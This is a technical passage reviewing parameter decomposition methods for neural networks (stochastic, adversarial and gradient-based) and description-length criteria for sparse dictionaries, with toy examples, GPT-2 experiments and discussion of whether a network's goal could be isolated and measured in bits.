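### One input, three subcomponents

An example layer has three neurons, each followed by a ReLU. On one input, subcomponent A adds 2 to the first neuron, B adds −1 to the second, and C adds −2 to the third. The second neuron also has a constant of 0.25, which the method doesn't decompose. The neurons' totals are 2, −0.75 and −2, so the layer outputs 2, 0 and 0.

The output depends on all of A, so A's importance is 1. Removing any amount of C leaves its neuron at or below zero, so C's importance is 0. On this input, B cancels the constant, and a quarter of B is enough to do that, so B's importance is 0.25. One random draw might then go as follows.

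| Subcomponent | Adds | Importance $g$ | Random $r$ | Mask $m$ | Neuron's total with the mask | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.25 − 0.55 = −0.30 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The output matches the original, as it would for any other draw.

Gradient attributions underestimate B's effect. The second neuron is at −0.75 in the original network, and a slight change to B's weights leaves it below zero, so the gradient and B's attribution are both zero. The older method would have ranked B equal to C, even though removing B completely raises the second output from 0 to 0.25.

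### What training adjusts

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictors together, to reduce a sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p .$$

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the subcomponents, as before. The reconstruction loss measures how much the output changes when the network runs with randomly masked weights. Masking every subcomponent at once makes that loss noisy, so the layerwise loss measures the same change with masks in only one layer at a time. One random draw of the masks per input at each training step was enough.

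With only these three losses, a predictor could output 1 for everything and incur no error. The last term, the importance penalty, pushes the predictions down. If the predictor in the example lowers B's importance from 0.25 to 0, the penalty falls, but a quarter of the random masks now leave too little of B, and the second output rises above zero. With the loss weights from the smallest toy experiment (1 on each reconstruction loss, 0.003 on the penalty, $p = 1$), the total loss is lowest at an importance of around 0.2. A trained importance is therefore a little below the true threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this shrinkage but doubt that it matters much, because an importance sets only the lowest value a mask may take.

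In a sparse dictionary, the usual penalty on activations needs $p$ no greater than 1. With $p = 2$, an activation of 1 would have a penalty of 1, while two activations of one half would have a total penalty of 0.5, so splitting a feature would lower the penalty. In stochastic parameter decomposition, splitting a needed subcomponent in two doubles the penalty at any $p$, because the network still needs both halves in full and each has an importance of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues used $p = 2$ in most of their experiments.

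Training with random masks also runs the test that attributions could only estimate. In the earlier counterexample of French, chess and arithmetic experts plus a leftover component, suppose the masks on a chess question are 1 for chess, 0.2 for French, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.5 for the leftover. The masked network is then half the original network plus half the chess expert, minus 0.3 of the French expert, plus 0.2 of the arithmetic one. That mixture is unlikely to play good chess. The loss rises, and since a random mask is almost never exactly 0, training can correct every component involved. Random draws may still miss a rare damaging combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues choose the masks adversarially in their 2026 paper on language models.

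### Toy networks again

Bushnaq and colleagues returned to the toy model of superposition in two sizes, then added versions with a copying matrix in the middle. The table compares how well the pieces recovered by the two methods match the columns of the true weight matrix. A perfect score is 1 throughout the table.

| Network | Direction, attribution-based | Length, attribution-based | Direction, stochastic | Length, stochastic |
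|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with copying matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with copying matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The small runs started with 20 subcomponents for each matrix. On the plain network, five became the five columns and the other fifteen shrank to almost nothing. With the copying matrix, seven stayed above negligible size, five for the features and two for the copying matrix, which has rank two. This is a modest test of Braun and colleagues' claim that parameter components can't grow in number the way the entries of a sparse dictionary do, because the method could have used the spare subcomponents but didn't.

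In the 100-function network, the decomposition depended on the penalty weight $\beta_3$. At a suitable weight, the input matrix split into one subcomponent per function and the output matrix stayed a single always-on block of 50. When the weight was too low, several subcomponents of the input matrix responded to the same function. When it was too high, the importances fell far below 1, the reconstruction losses rose, and the output matrix broke up into roughly one piece per function. The attribution-based method had produced a similar split. The developers have since blamed the output matrix's breakup on a detail of the code that let importances drop slightly below 0.

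So a badly chosen setting can still produce the wrong answer, as $k$ did, but here the warning signs are visible to someone who doesn't know the right one. Bushnaq and colleagues turn this into advice for choosing the penalty:

- The masked network should perform almost as well as the original.
- The reconstruction error should be no larger than superposition noise could plausibly explain.
- For most inputs, at least some importances should reach 1.
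- If none of a network's mechanisms are known, a researcher can plant one, such as a copying matrix inside a language model, and check that it comes back as a single component.

Stochastic parameter decomposition also mostly did well at recovering mechanisms that span layers. When the 50 neurons were divided between two layers, each function had subcomponents in both, and the two output matrices together formed one always-on component of rank 50. The neurons' contributions were slightly too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why. They also decomposed a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions, whereas the attribution-based method had worked poorly beyond two layers. The results for these deeper networks varied with the random starting point. They did not test the new method on the hand-written network that the attribution-based method had handled badly.

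The penalty weight also varied, from 0.003 for the smallest network to 0.000005 for the three-layer one, although some of that 600-fold difference must reflect the networks' different sizes. The other loss weights stayed at 1. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company the developers had joined, concedes that the method "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings and that they had tried it only where they knew what to look for. The method clearly improves on one that needed the right answer to choose $k$, but the evidence comes from small networks built to have tidy mechanisms.

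### What became of the bits

The stochastic method has no formula in bits like the one the attribution-based method started from. Every subcomponent has rank one by construction, so the method needs no rank penalty, and the importance penalty replaces the count of components in use. When all importances are 0 or 1, the penalty equals the number of subcomponents in use. If specifying the index and strength of each takes the same number of bits, fewer subcomponents means fewer bits. But $\beta_3$ only sets how much error to accept for a smaller penalty and has no meaning in bits.

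Stochastic parameter decomposition does not group subcomponents into components. In the 100-function network, an input with one active feature uses 51 subcomponents, one from the input matrix and 50 from the output matrix. Listing them separately takes 867 bits, at 7 bits for each index and 10 for each strength. Treating the 50 as one component saves 49 indices and gives the 524 bits counted earlier. The importance penalty is 51 with or without this grouping. Bushnaq and colleagues did the grouping themselves because they knew which subcomponents belonged together. They say that a general method would have to combine the separate and shared codes from Braun and colleagues' formula, and their 2026 paper adds an explicit grouping step.

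In stochastic parameter decomposition, an importance is a lower limit on a mask, and every mask between it and 1 gives the same output, so a sender could round all the nonzero importances up to 1 and send only the indices. That would make $\alpha$, the number of bits per strength, zero, and the older formula would then merge any two parts that are ever in use together. To avoid that, $\alpha$ would have to count the bits for something else, such as how strongly each subcomponent is active, and the stochastic method doesn't specify what.

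Pieces that the network uses on every input cause the most trouble for isolating a goal. A rank-50 matrix can be written as a sum of 50 rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. If the network uses all 50 pieces on every input, every way of splitting the matrix has the same penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the individual pieces then need not correspond to anything in particular, and only their sum is well defined. The method would therefore give no reason to separate an always-on goal from other always-on machinery in the same matrix.

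Bushnaq and colleagues are also unsure that their subcomponents allow the shortest possible description. Each predictor's only input is one number from its own layer. Suppose that, in the example above, a later layer ignored the second neuron on this input. B's true importance would then be 0, but its predictor gets no information from later layers and might well keep it at 0.25. Counting unneeded subcomponents as in use would make the description too long. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest giving the predictors information from the whole network. The penalty also counts each layer separately, so the method still favors mechanisms that sit in one layer.

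### Decomposing gradients instead

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) describes a related method that decomposes gradients instead of splitting the weights. It pairs each input with another chosen at random and computes how the difference between the two outputs would change if each weight changed slightly. This gives one gradient per pair, with one entry per weight. The method then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, so that a few of them are enough to reconstruct each gradient. Like the attribution-based method, it keeps only the largest contributions in each batch, here the top 10%.

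Chrisman and colleagues' method found the five features in the toy model of superposition, with a reconstruction error of 19%. The error was 6.4% on a network of ten inputs whose mechanisms share weights, and 32% on a four-layer network that squares its inputs. Chrisman and colleagues attributed much of the 32% error to the 10% rule, which, with five subnetworks, allowed an average of only half a subnetwork per input. They also tried the method on one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, using 100 subnetworks. One subnetwork had its largest effect just after the word "Thank", where the model predicts "you". The error was 40%, in a run they describe as having little tuning or computing power. The error for a block of an image classifier was 23%.

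These subnetworks could be useful for editing a model because they show which weight changes would move the output on which inputs. They are less useful for counting bits. The method scales every direction to the same length and doesn't require the directions to add up to the network's weights, so the subnetworks' total bits would not equal the network's. It also relies on local gradients, so it would miss a weight like B's, whose gradient is zero even though the network needs it.

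## What has parameter decomposition found in language models?

Unlike the toy networks, language models have no known right answer to check a decomposition against. They also read text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and a subcomponent may matter at one token but not at the next, so the method has to predict each subcomponent's importance at every token.

### Two sentences in GPT-2

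Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended stochastic parameter decomposition to sequences. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", a predictor that receives only its own token may have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, although the later one probably matters more for what the network does at "manager". Their predictors also use information from the other tokens.

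They first decomposed a small transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. A transformer moves information between tokens by attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, and a token whose query matches another token's key receives that token's value. One weight matrix computes the queries, one the keys and one the values, and a fourth writes out the result. A layer usually has several heads, which do these lookups in parallel, but this network had two layers with one head each. Every training text contained a special token twice, once at a random place and once at the end, and the network had to predict the token that followed its first appearance. This takes two lookups. In the first, the token after the first special token receives the information that it follows a special token. In the second, the final token uses that information to find it.

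The decomposition mostly fitted this account. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one subcomponent each, active mostly at the tokens where the lookups happen. The value matrix in the second layer needed 11, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to pass on which of 128 possible tokens the lookup found. However, attention in the decomposed first layer differed noticeably from the original's.

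Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". These sentences use very little of the network, so training can write a shortcut into the idle weights, such as a few rank-one matrices in the last layer that output the right sport, and mark everything else as unneeded. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith swapped in the decomposed weights for only a random selection of layers at a time, so that a shortcut in any one layer would not always be in use.

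The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents in total. Three stood out, all in the first MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each token separately). Two were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Removing either athlete's directions from the original weights sharply lowered the probability of the right sport in that athlete's sentence and barely changed the other athlete's. The model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with Tiger Woods, so the edit had removed the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse link. Most of 100 other facts were also unaffected.

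This is decent evidence that a fact can correspond to one or two rank-one directions. The figure of 96 is much harder to interpret, because it is the number of subcomponents needed for two sentences, and a subcomponent that looks specific to Tiger Woods might have other uses that don't show up in them. Christensen and Smith also point out that an attention head with no active subcomponents still runs and spreads its attention evenly over the tokens, so their count leaves out some of what the network does.

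### Searching for the worst masks

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all four layers of a language model they had trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. Of the model's 67 million weights, they split the 28 million in the layers' 24 weight matrices and left out the rest, a table that turns tokens into activations and back. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps the importances and the mask rule of the stochastic method but does not rely on random masks alone.

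Random masks mostly test the average case. Suppose the output goes wrong only when ten particular unneeded subcomponents all have masks below 0.2. Random draws produce that combination about once in ten million tries, so training would almost never correct the fault. The adversarial method searches for such combinations by choosing the numbers $r_c$, which place each mask between the importance and 1, instead of drawing them at random. It calculates how the output error would change if each $r_c$ changed slightly, moves all of them in the direction that increases the error, keeps them between 0 and 1, and repeats. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the error under both these masks and random ones, with equal weight on each.

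Restarting this search for every batch of text would be slow, so during training the $r_c$ carry over from one batch to the next and take three steps each time. In testing, the search starts afresh but must use the same $r_c$ for a subcomponent across a whole batch, so it looks for faults that recur in many texts. A search that could tailor its masks to a single text might add up harmless interference until the output changed. The search was necessary, because when Bushnaq and colleagues trained without it, they could find masks of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made the reconstruction worse than random.

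They also changed how the decomposition accounts for all the weights. Whatever the subcomponents of a matrix leave out becomes a component of its own, the remainder:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_{c} U_c V_c^\top.$$

The subcomponents and the remainder therefore always add up to the trained weights exactly. The remainder's importance is fixed at 0, so the masks can remove any amount of it. If the output depends on something in the remainder, removing it raises the error, and training moves that part into the subcomponents. A separate penalty keeps the remainder small, since it can have any rank and might otherwise hide a complicated mechanism.

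A single transformer now predicts all the importances from the activations at every layer and token. This addresses the earlier concern that predictors restricted to their own layer would keep subcomponents that later layers ignore. The predictor's listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Its size doesn't lengthen the message in the communication problem behind the bit count, because only the sender needs it. But anyone who wants to know when the network needs a subcomponent has to use the predictor.

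### A penalty on frequent use

A rank-one matrix can still hold two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that did one job when activations pointed along their input direction and another when activations pointed the opposite way. The importance penalty does not favor splitting such a subcomponent, because the two halves together would be important at least as often as the original.

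They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use. If $s_c$ is the number of tokens in a batch at which subcomponent $c$ is important, the new penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c).$$

Suppose a subcomponent is important at 1,000 tokens and does one job at 500 of them and a different job at the other 500. If it is left whole, its penalty is $1{,}000 \times 9.97$, or about 9,970. If it is split in two, the total penalty is $2 \times 500 \times 8.97$, or about 8,970. Splitting lowers this penalty by about a tenth, whereas the importance penalty is the same either way.

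Bushnaq and colleagues chose this form largely by trial and error, but they give a partial justification in terms of bits. A computer stores a subcomponent's numbers with limited precision, and the rounding error does some harm each time the network uses the subcomponent. Subcomponents that the network uses more often therefore need more precise numbers to keep the total harm below a fixed limit. If the harm grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number, so the required precision rises with $\log_2 s_c$.

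This counts storage bits, which the older formula left out. They are the bits needed to write down a component's own weights to the precision that matters. But the penalty counts that precision every time the network uses the subcomponent, whereas a stored file would contain the numbers once. Bushnaq and colleagues call the penalty one possible proxy for simplicity and don't claim it is the best.

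### Grouping subcomponents by description length

The stochastic method left its users to group subcomponents into components by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote an algorithm for it, based on a cost much like the one Braun and colleagues derived:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i).$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens at which at least one member of group $i$ is necessary, and $r_i$ is the group's total rank. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. At each step it ranks all pairs of groups by how much merging them would lower the cost, then picks one pair at random, nearly always from the top few. The randomness helps it avoid being stuck with a poor early choice. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the cost.

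With 10,000 groups and $\alpha$ at 10, two equally common subcomponents merge if each is important at more than 60% of the tokens where the other is. $\alpha$ matters as much as it did in the older formula, where it was the number of bits in one component's strength. Here it stands for the bits needed to send the rank-one matrices themselves to someone who wants an explanation of a single input and has no list of components to look them up in.

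Taken literally, that description length would be about 12,300 bits for a subcomponent of one of the attention matrices, which has 1,536 numbers at 8 bits each. With $\alpha$ that high, two subcomponents would merge only if they coincided more than 99.9% of the time. In practice, $\alpha$ expresses how much a reader minds having more machinery to inspect. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully.

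The grouping also depends only on which subcomponents the network needs at the same token. In an induction head, the query and the key act at different tokens, so the algorithm might never join them. One group it did find combines a subcomponent in layer 1 with two in layer 2 (counting from 0), all of which respond mainly to opening angle brackets. Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually.

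### Ten thousand subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The network needed 205 of these, or 2.1%, at a typical token. An index into a list of about 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so just listing the subcomponents in use takes about 2,700 bits per token.

The subcomponents reproduce the model well when all of them are present, and less well when only the needed ones are. The table gives the prediction error on new text and how far through training the original model had the same error.

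| Weights in use | Error | Share of training at which the original did as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Random masks keep on average half of each subcomponent with an importance of 0, and they perform better than removing those subcomponents altogether. This suggests that subcomponents the method marks as unneeded still contribute a little. When other researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4's activations with a sparse dictionary of 16 million entries, they recovered about 10% on the same measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite this result as favourable to their method, but the comparison is rough because the models are so different.

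Adversarial masks show a larger weakness. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the divergence from the original model was 0.83. It was 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the weights in the model's matrices to zero gives about 67. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents wrecks the model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, but they expect that a better search during training could make the decomposition much more robust.

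Bushnaq and colleagues compared the method with transcoders, which are wide layers trained to imitate an MLP layer while using only a few of their units at a time. For the same number of active units, the subcomponents damaged the model's predictions less, even when the count allowed for the different sizes of the units. But the subcomponents had been trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations. When the researchers trained both on the final output, the subcomponents' general advantage disappeared, although the transcoders did worse when tested under conditions that differed from their training.

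Subcomponents and transcoders were about equally easy to interpret. In an intruder test, a language model is given several texts on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than those trained on the final output, provided that the test ignored importances below 0.1.

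The decomposition has a clearer advantage in counting. Transcoders with more units use nearly all of them, and Bushnaq and colleagues confirmed that the extra units mostly split existing features into narrower ones. When they varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This is better evidence than the toy networks gave that the count reflects the network and not the number of subcomponents available. The count still depends on the definition, because these figures include only subcomponents that the network needs at least once in a million tokens. The main decomposition, which is one of those runs, has nearly 10,000 by the other definition.

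### Subcomponents that serve several behaviours

Attention heads often share work, which makes them hard to study one at a time. A single subcomponent can span several heads. In layer 1, one subcomponent of the query matrix is important at 96.7% of tokens, and one of the key matrix at 99.8%. Together they make several heads attend from each token to the tokens just before it. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all of those heads.

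The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which is important at 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, sometimes many tokens back. Because the query subcomponent serves both behaviours, anyone counting the bits needed to describe one of them has to decide whether to include all, part or none of that subcomponent's bits.

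A rarer query subcomponent shows why importance depends on context. It responds to most forms of verbs such as "to be" and "to seem", but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". A query has an effect only when it matches a key, and two key subcomponents provide that match on those words. The query subcomponent responds just as strongly after "she" or "they", but it isn't needed there.

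### Six subcomponents or 160

To find out how the model makes one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and learned new importances for that prediction alone, with the same pressure to keep few. One such prediction is "his" after "The prince lost", which the model gives a probability of 0.512. They learned the importances in two ways. In plain masking, the model runs with every subcomponent multiplied by its importance, which removes those with an importance of 0. In adversarial pruning, the model must also make the prediction under random masks and masks chosen to disrupt it.

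| Prediction | Original probability | Subcomponents kept, plain masking | Subcomponents kept, adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "his" after "The prince lost" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| ">" after "<u,v" | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

Of the six subcomponents for "her", four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", where the model makes its prediction. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six in use, the probability of "her" is 0.895, much higher than in the full model. It is 0.969 under random masks but drops below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. Pruning with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents, and these did just as badly under adversarial masks.

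The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" when all the others are off. But the full model also has subcomponents that favour other words, and others that normally suppress them. Plain masking removes both groups, which is also why the six do better than the full model. Adversarial masks can restore the subcomponents that favour other words without the ones that suppress them.

The bracket example shows another form of the same error. In the original model, removing the layer 1 attention outputs that the larger graph keeps cuts the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the larger graph under plain masking leaves the probability at about 1. A researcher who used plain masking would conclude that the prediction doesn't depend on these outputs.

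Counting a behaviour's components by finding the smallest set that reproduces it therefore gives a number that is far too low. At 13.3 bits per index, specifying the prediction of "his" takes 80 bits with six subcomponents and about 2,100 with 160. This bias matters for goals because a goal's description would look short if a small set of weights made the model act as if it had that goal. The set might leave out whatever keeps the model's other tendencies from taking over, and the bits needed to specify the omitted part would then be counted under capabilities or not at all.

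The larger count, 160 subcomponents, isn't the true one either. Even with all of them kept, four steps of adversarial search reduce the probability of "his" to 0.383. With more steps, more subcomponents would probably be needed, and a heavier penalty on importances would leave fewer. Some of the 160 surely serve many other predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared the larger graphs for the prince and the princess, 95 subcomponents appeared in both at the same place in the sentence. Those 95 are tied to this kind of sentence rather than to either pronoun, so adding the two full graphs together would count them twice.

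The six subcomponents in the prince graph respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only these six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default and that the model needs a specific signal to choose "her". The number of components needed for "his" therefore depends on whether the default counts as part of the behaviour.

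### Changing one subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix of layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but not to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the output direction of one of the six with the direction that stands for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

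The edit worked, and Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard way of adjusting a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both. The manual edit needs no training examples, so it could be useful where they are hard to get. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model had so few subcomponents devoted to them, so the test shows what is possible in a favourable case.

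### Larger models

Applying the adversarial method to a new model usually requires retuning several settings, especially the penalty on importances and the learning rates. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) propose a different way to decompose large models in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They argue that a method which judges subcomponents mainly by the model's final output gets a poor signal in a deep network, because the effect of any one matrix passes through all the later layers. They instead decompose one matrix at a time and compare the result with that matrix's own output.

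The method jointly learns a sparse dictionary of activations and a set of rank-one weight components, one for each dictionary feature. At each token, an encoder turns on a few features. These features have to rebuild the activations, and their paired components have to turn the matrix's input into approximately its usual output. Each component therefore has a feature that shows when it is in use. A transcoder is the special case in which the same direction both detects the feature and reads the input.

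Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. On Gemma, their components scored 0.62 in an intruder test, while the adversarial method's scored 0.20, the same as guessing. The adversarial method's components were also more redundant, with an average overlap of 0.44 between the tokens on which two components were active, compared with 0.03 for the new method. The gap was also clear on Qwen. Adding the new method's local comparison to the adversarial method improved it, but not enough to match the new method.

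This outside test of the adversarial method counts against using it unchanged on bigger models. But a score equal to guessing suggests that the run found almost nothing, perhaps because the method fails in deep networks or because this run needed different settings. The intruder test also measures whether a component is active on similar texts, so it can't show whether the component is a real part of the weights.

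In GPT-2 small, the new method recovered a known mechanism. If a sentence says that John and Mary go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, the model can tell that the recipient is Mary. Earlier work had traced this ability to attention heads that detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. Without any information about these heads, the method found weight components that do each of these jobs and showed which components pass information to which others.

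The new method is considerably less suited to counting bits than the adversarial method. Cao and colleagues tried the adversarial method's extra requirements on the weights and on removing components independently, but dropped them after finding mixed or harmful effects. Their components therefore need not add up to the trained matrix, and the number of bits in the part they miss is unknown. Training tests the components only with the inactive ones removed completely, much like the plain masking that kept six subcomponents for "her". Cao and colleagues also set the number of components in use in advance, to an average of 32 per token for all three models, so that number doesn't measure how much of a matrix a token needs.

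## What does a description-length criterion for sparse dictionaries measure?

Before parameter decomposition, researchers mostly decomposed language models with sparse dictionaries, which describe a network's activations, not its weights. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed choosing among dictionaries by description length. Three months later, Braun and colleagues published their similar measure for weights. If a network represents its goal in its activations, a dictionary might contain an entry for it, and the criterion would assign that entry a length in bits.

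A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary from examples. In GPT-2 small, the activations at one token are a list of 768 numbers. The encoder turns that list into a much longer one, perhaps 25,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the long list belongs to one dictionary entry, and each entry has a direction in the 768-dimensional space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the number in its position and adds up the results:

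$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of entry $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $D$ is the number of entries, and $b$ is a list of numbers that stays the same for every token. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to the real activations while holding most strengths at zero, either by penalising the strengths or by keeping only the largest few. A researcher then reads the texts on which an entry is active and tries to work out what the entry stands for.

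### Why sparsity splits features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates a problem with sparsity. Suppose a network represents a colour (red, green or blue) and a shape (circle, square or triangle). A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, uses two entries per input. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination such as "blue square", uses only one. The nine-entry dictionary is sparser, but it hides that the network represents colour and shape separately.

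Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that a single dictionary entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three in a larger dictionary. Researchers call this feature splitting. Some splits draw a useful distinction, but optimizing for sparsity also favors useless ones. At the extreme, the dictionary is a copy of the data, with one entry for every activation vector, and each token uses exactly one entry.

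### Charging for the index

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore charge for saying which entries are active. As in Braun and colleagues' count, someone sends a friend an index and a strength for each part in use. Here the friend has to rebuild the activations to within an agreed error, and also needs the decoder, which is sent only once. If $L_0$ entries are active and a strength takes $B$ bits, one token takes at most about

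$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)\ \text{bits}.$$

In a dictionary of 32,768 entries, an index takes 15 bits. If each strength takes 7 bits, an active entry takes 22, and a token with 50 active entries takes 1,100. A dictionary twice as large needs 16 bits per index, so it shortens the token's description only if it reaches the same accuracy with 47 or fewer active entries, which take 1,081 bits. With 49, the token's code would be sparser but would take 1,127 bits.

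The formula leaves out the decoder because its length is fixed, so it adds fewer bits per token as the data grow. At 8 bits per number, the 32,768 directions take about 200 million bits, which is 200 bits per token for a message of a million tokens and 0.2 for a billion.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to an existing GPT-2 autoencoder and to two extremes:

| How the friend gets one token's activations | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits |
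|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The 768 activations themselves | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because the 1,999 bits of the index were multiplied by the 7 bits of the strength instead of added to them. With the sum corrected, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but its advantage over one entry per text shrinks from about tenfold to 30%. It is also the only lossy option of the three, capturing 93% of the variance in the activations. The strongest objection to using one entry per text is that it needs a dictionary of about $10^{601}$ entries, which no amount of data could justify and which the formula doesn't count.

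### Where the criterion stops splitting, and where it doesn't

To choose a dictionary, Ayonrinde and colleagues set an error level, train several autoencoders that meet it, and round the strengths as coarsely as that level allows. They then compute the entropy of each entry's strengths, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would need given how often each value occurs. Recording whether an entry is on takes one bit per token if it is on at half of all tokens, but only 0.011 bits if it is on at one token in a thousand.

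In their toy case, two yes-or-no features, A and B, can occur together. The dictionary can have one entry for each, or it can split them into "A alone", "B alone" and "both". If each feature occurs on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, the two-entry dictionary takes 0.938 bits per input and the three-entry one takes 0.954. Minimizing description length therefore favors two entries, while maximizing sparsity favors three, because splitting reduces the average number of active entries from 0.20 to 0.19. If each feature still occurs on 10% of inputs but they coincide on 8%, the three-entry dictionary takes only 0.685 bits, and the split is worthwhile.

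But given enough data, the formula still favours one entry for each combination of colour and shape, because every input has both. Suppose there are 100 colours and 100 shapes. With 200 separate entries, two of them active, a token takes 29.3 bits. With 10,000 combined entries, one of them active, it takes 20.3. The larger dictionary needs 9,800 extra directions, or about 60 million bits in GPT-2 small, but it saves 9 bits per token, so its total description is shorter after fewer than seven million tokens. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million. Separate entries would do better if colour and shape also varied in strength, because a combined entry has only one strength to represent both.

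Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, found the same tendency in a toy model with known concepts. In one case, a dictionary with two entries has to describe three concepts, and the second concept can have its own entry or one that mixes it with the first. The mixed entry gives the lower error exactly when the second concept occurs with the first more often than without it. Mencattini and colleagues assume perpendicular concepts that are either on or off, and they say that their theorems don't describe real autoencoders exactly. Like the formula above, their objective doesn't count the dictionary's own parameters.

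The evidence that description length picks out meaningful features comes mainly from an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths to the same error. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones learned near-copies of whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description had an intermediate width, and its entries looked like pen strokes. This is an encouraging result on a small problem, where a person can see that strokes are sensible parts. But the procedure counts only the bits for the strengths and leaves out the decoder. Because MNIST has only 60,000 training images, a decoder with a thousand entries at 5 bits per pixel would add about 65 bits per image.

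### No unique dictionary

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries. They moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Adding entries unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error, so it had been missing information. In the 1,536-entry dictionary, 657 entries had no close match in the 768-entry one, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Other entries in the larger dictionaries were finer versions of entries in the smaller ones, and some resembled several of those entries, as "blue square" would resemble "blue" and "square".

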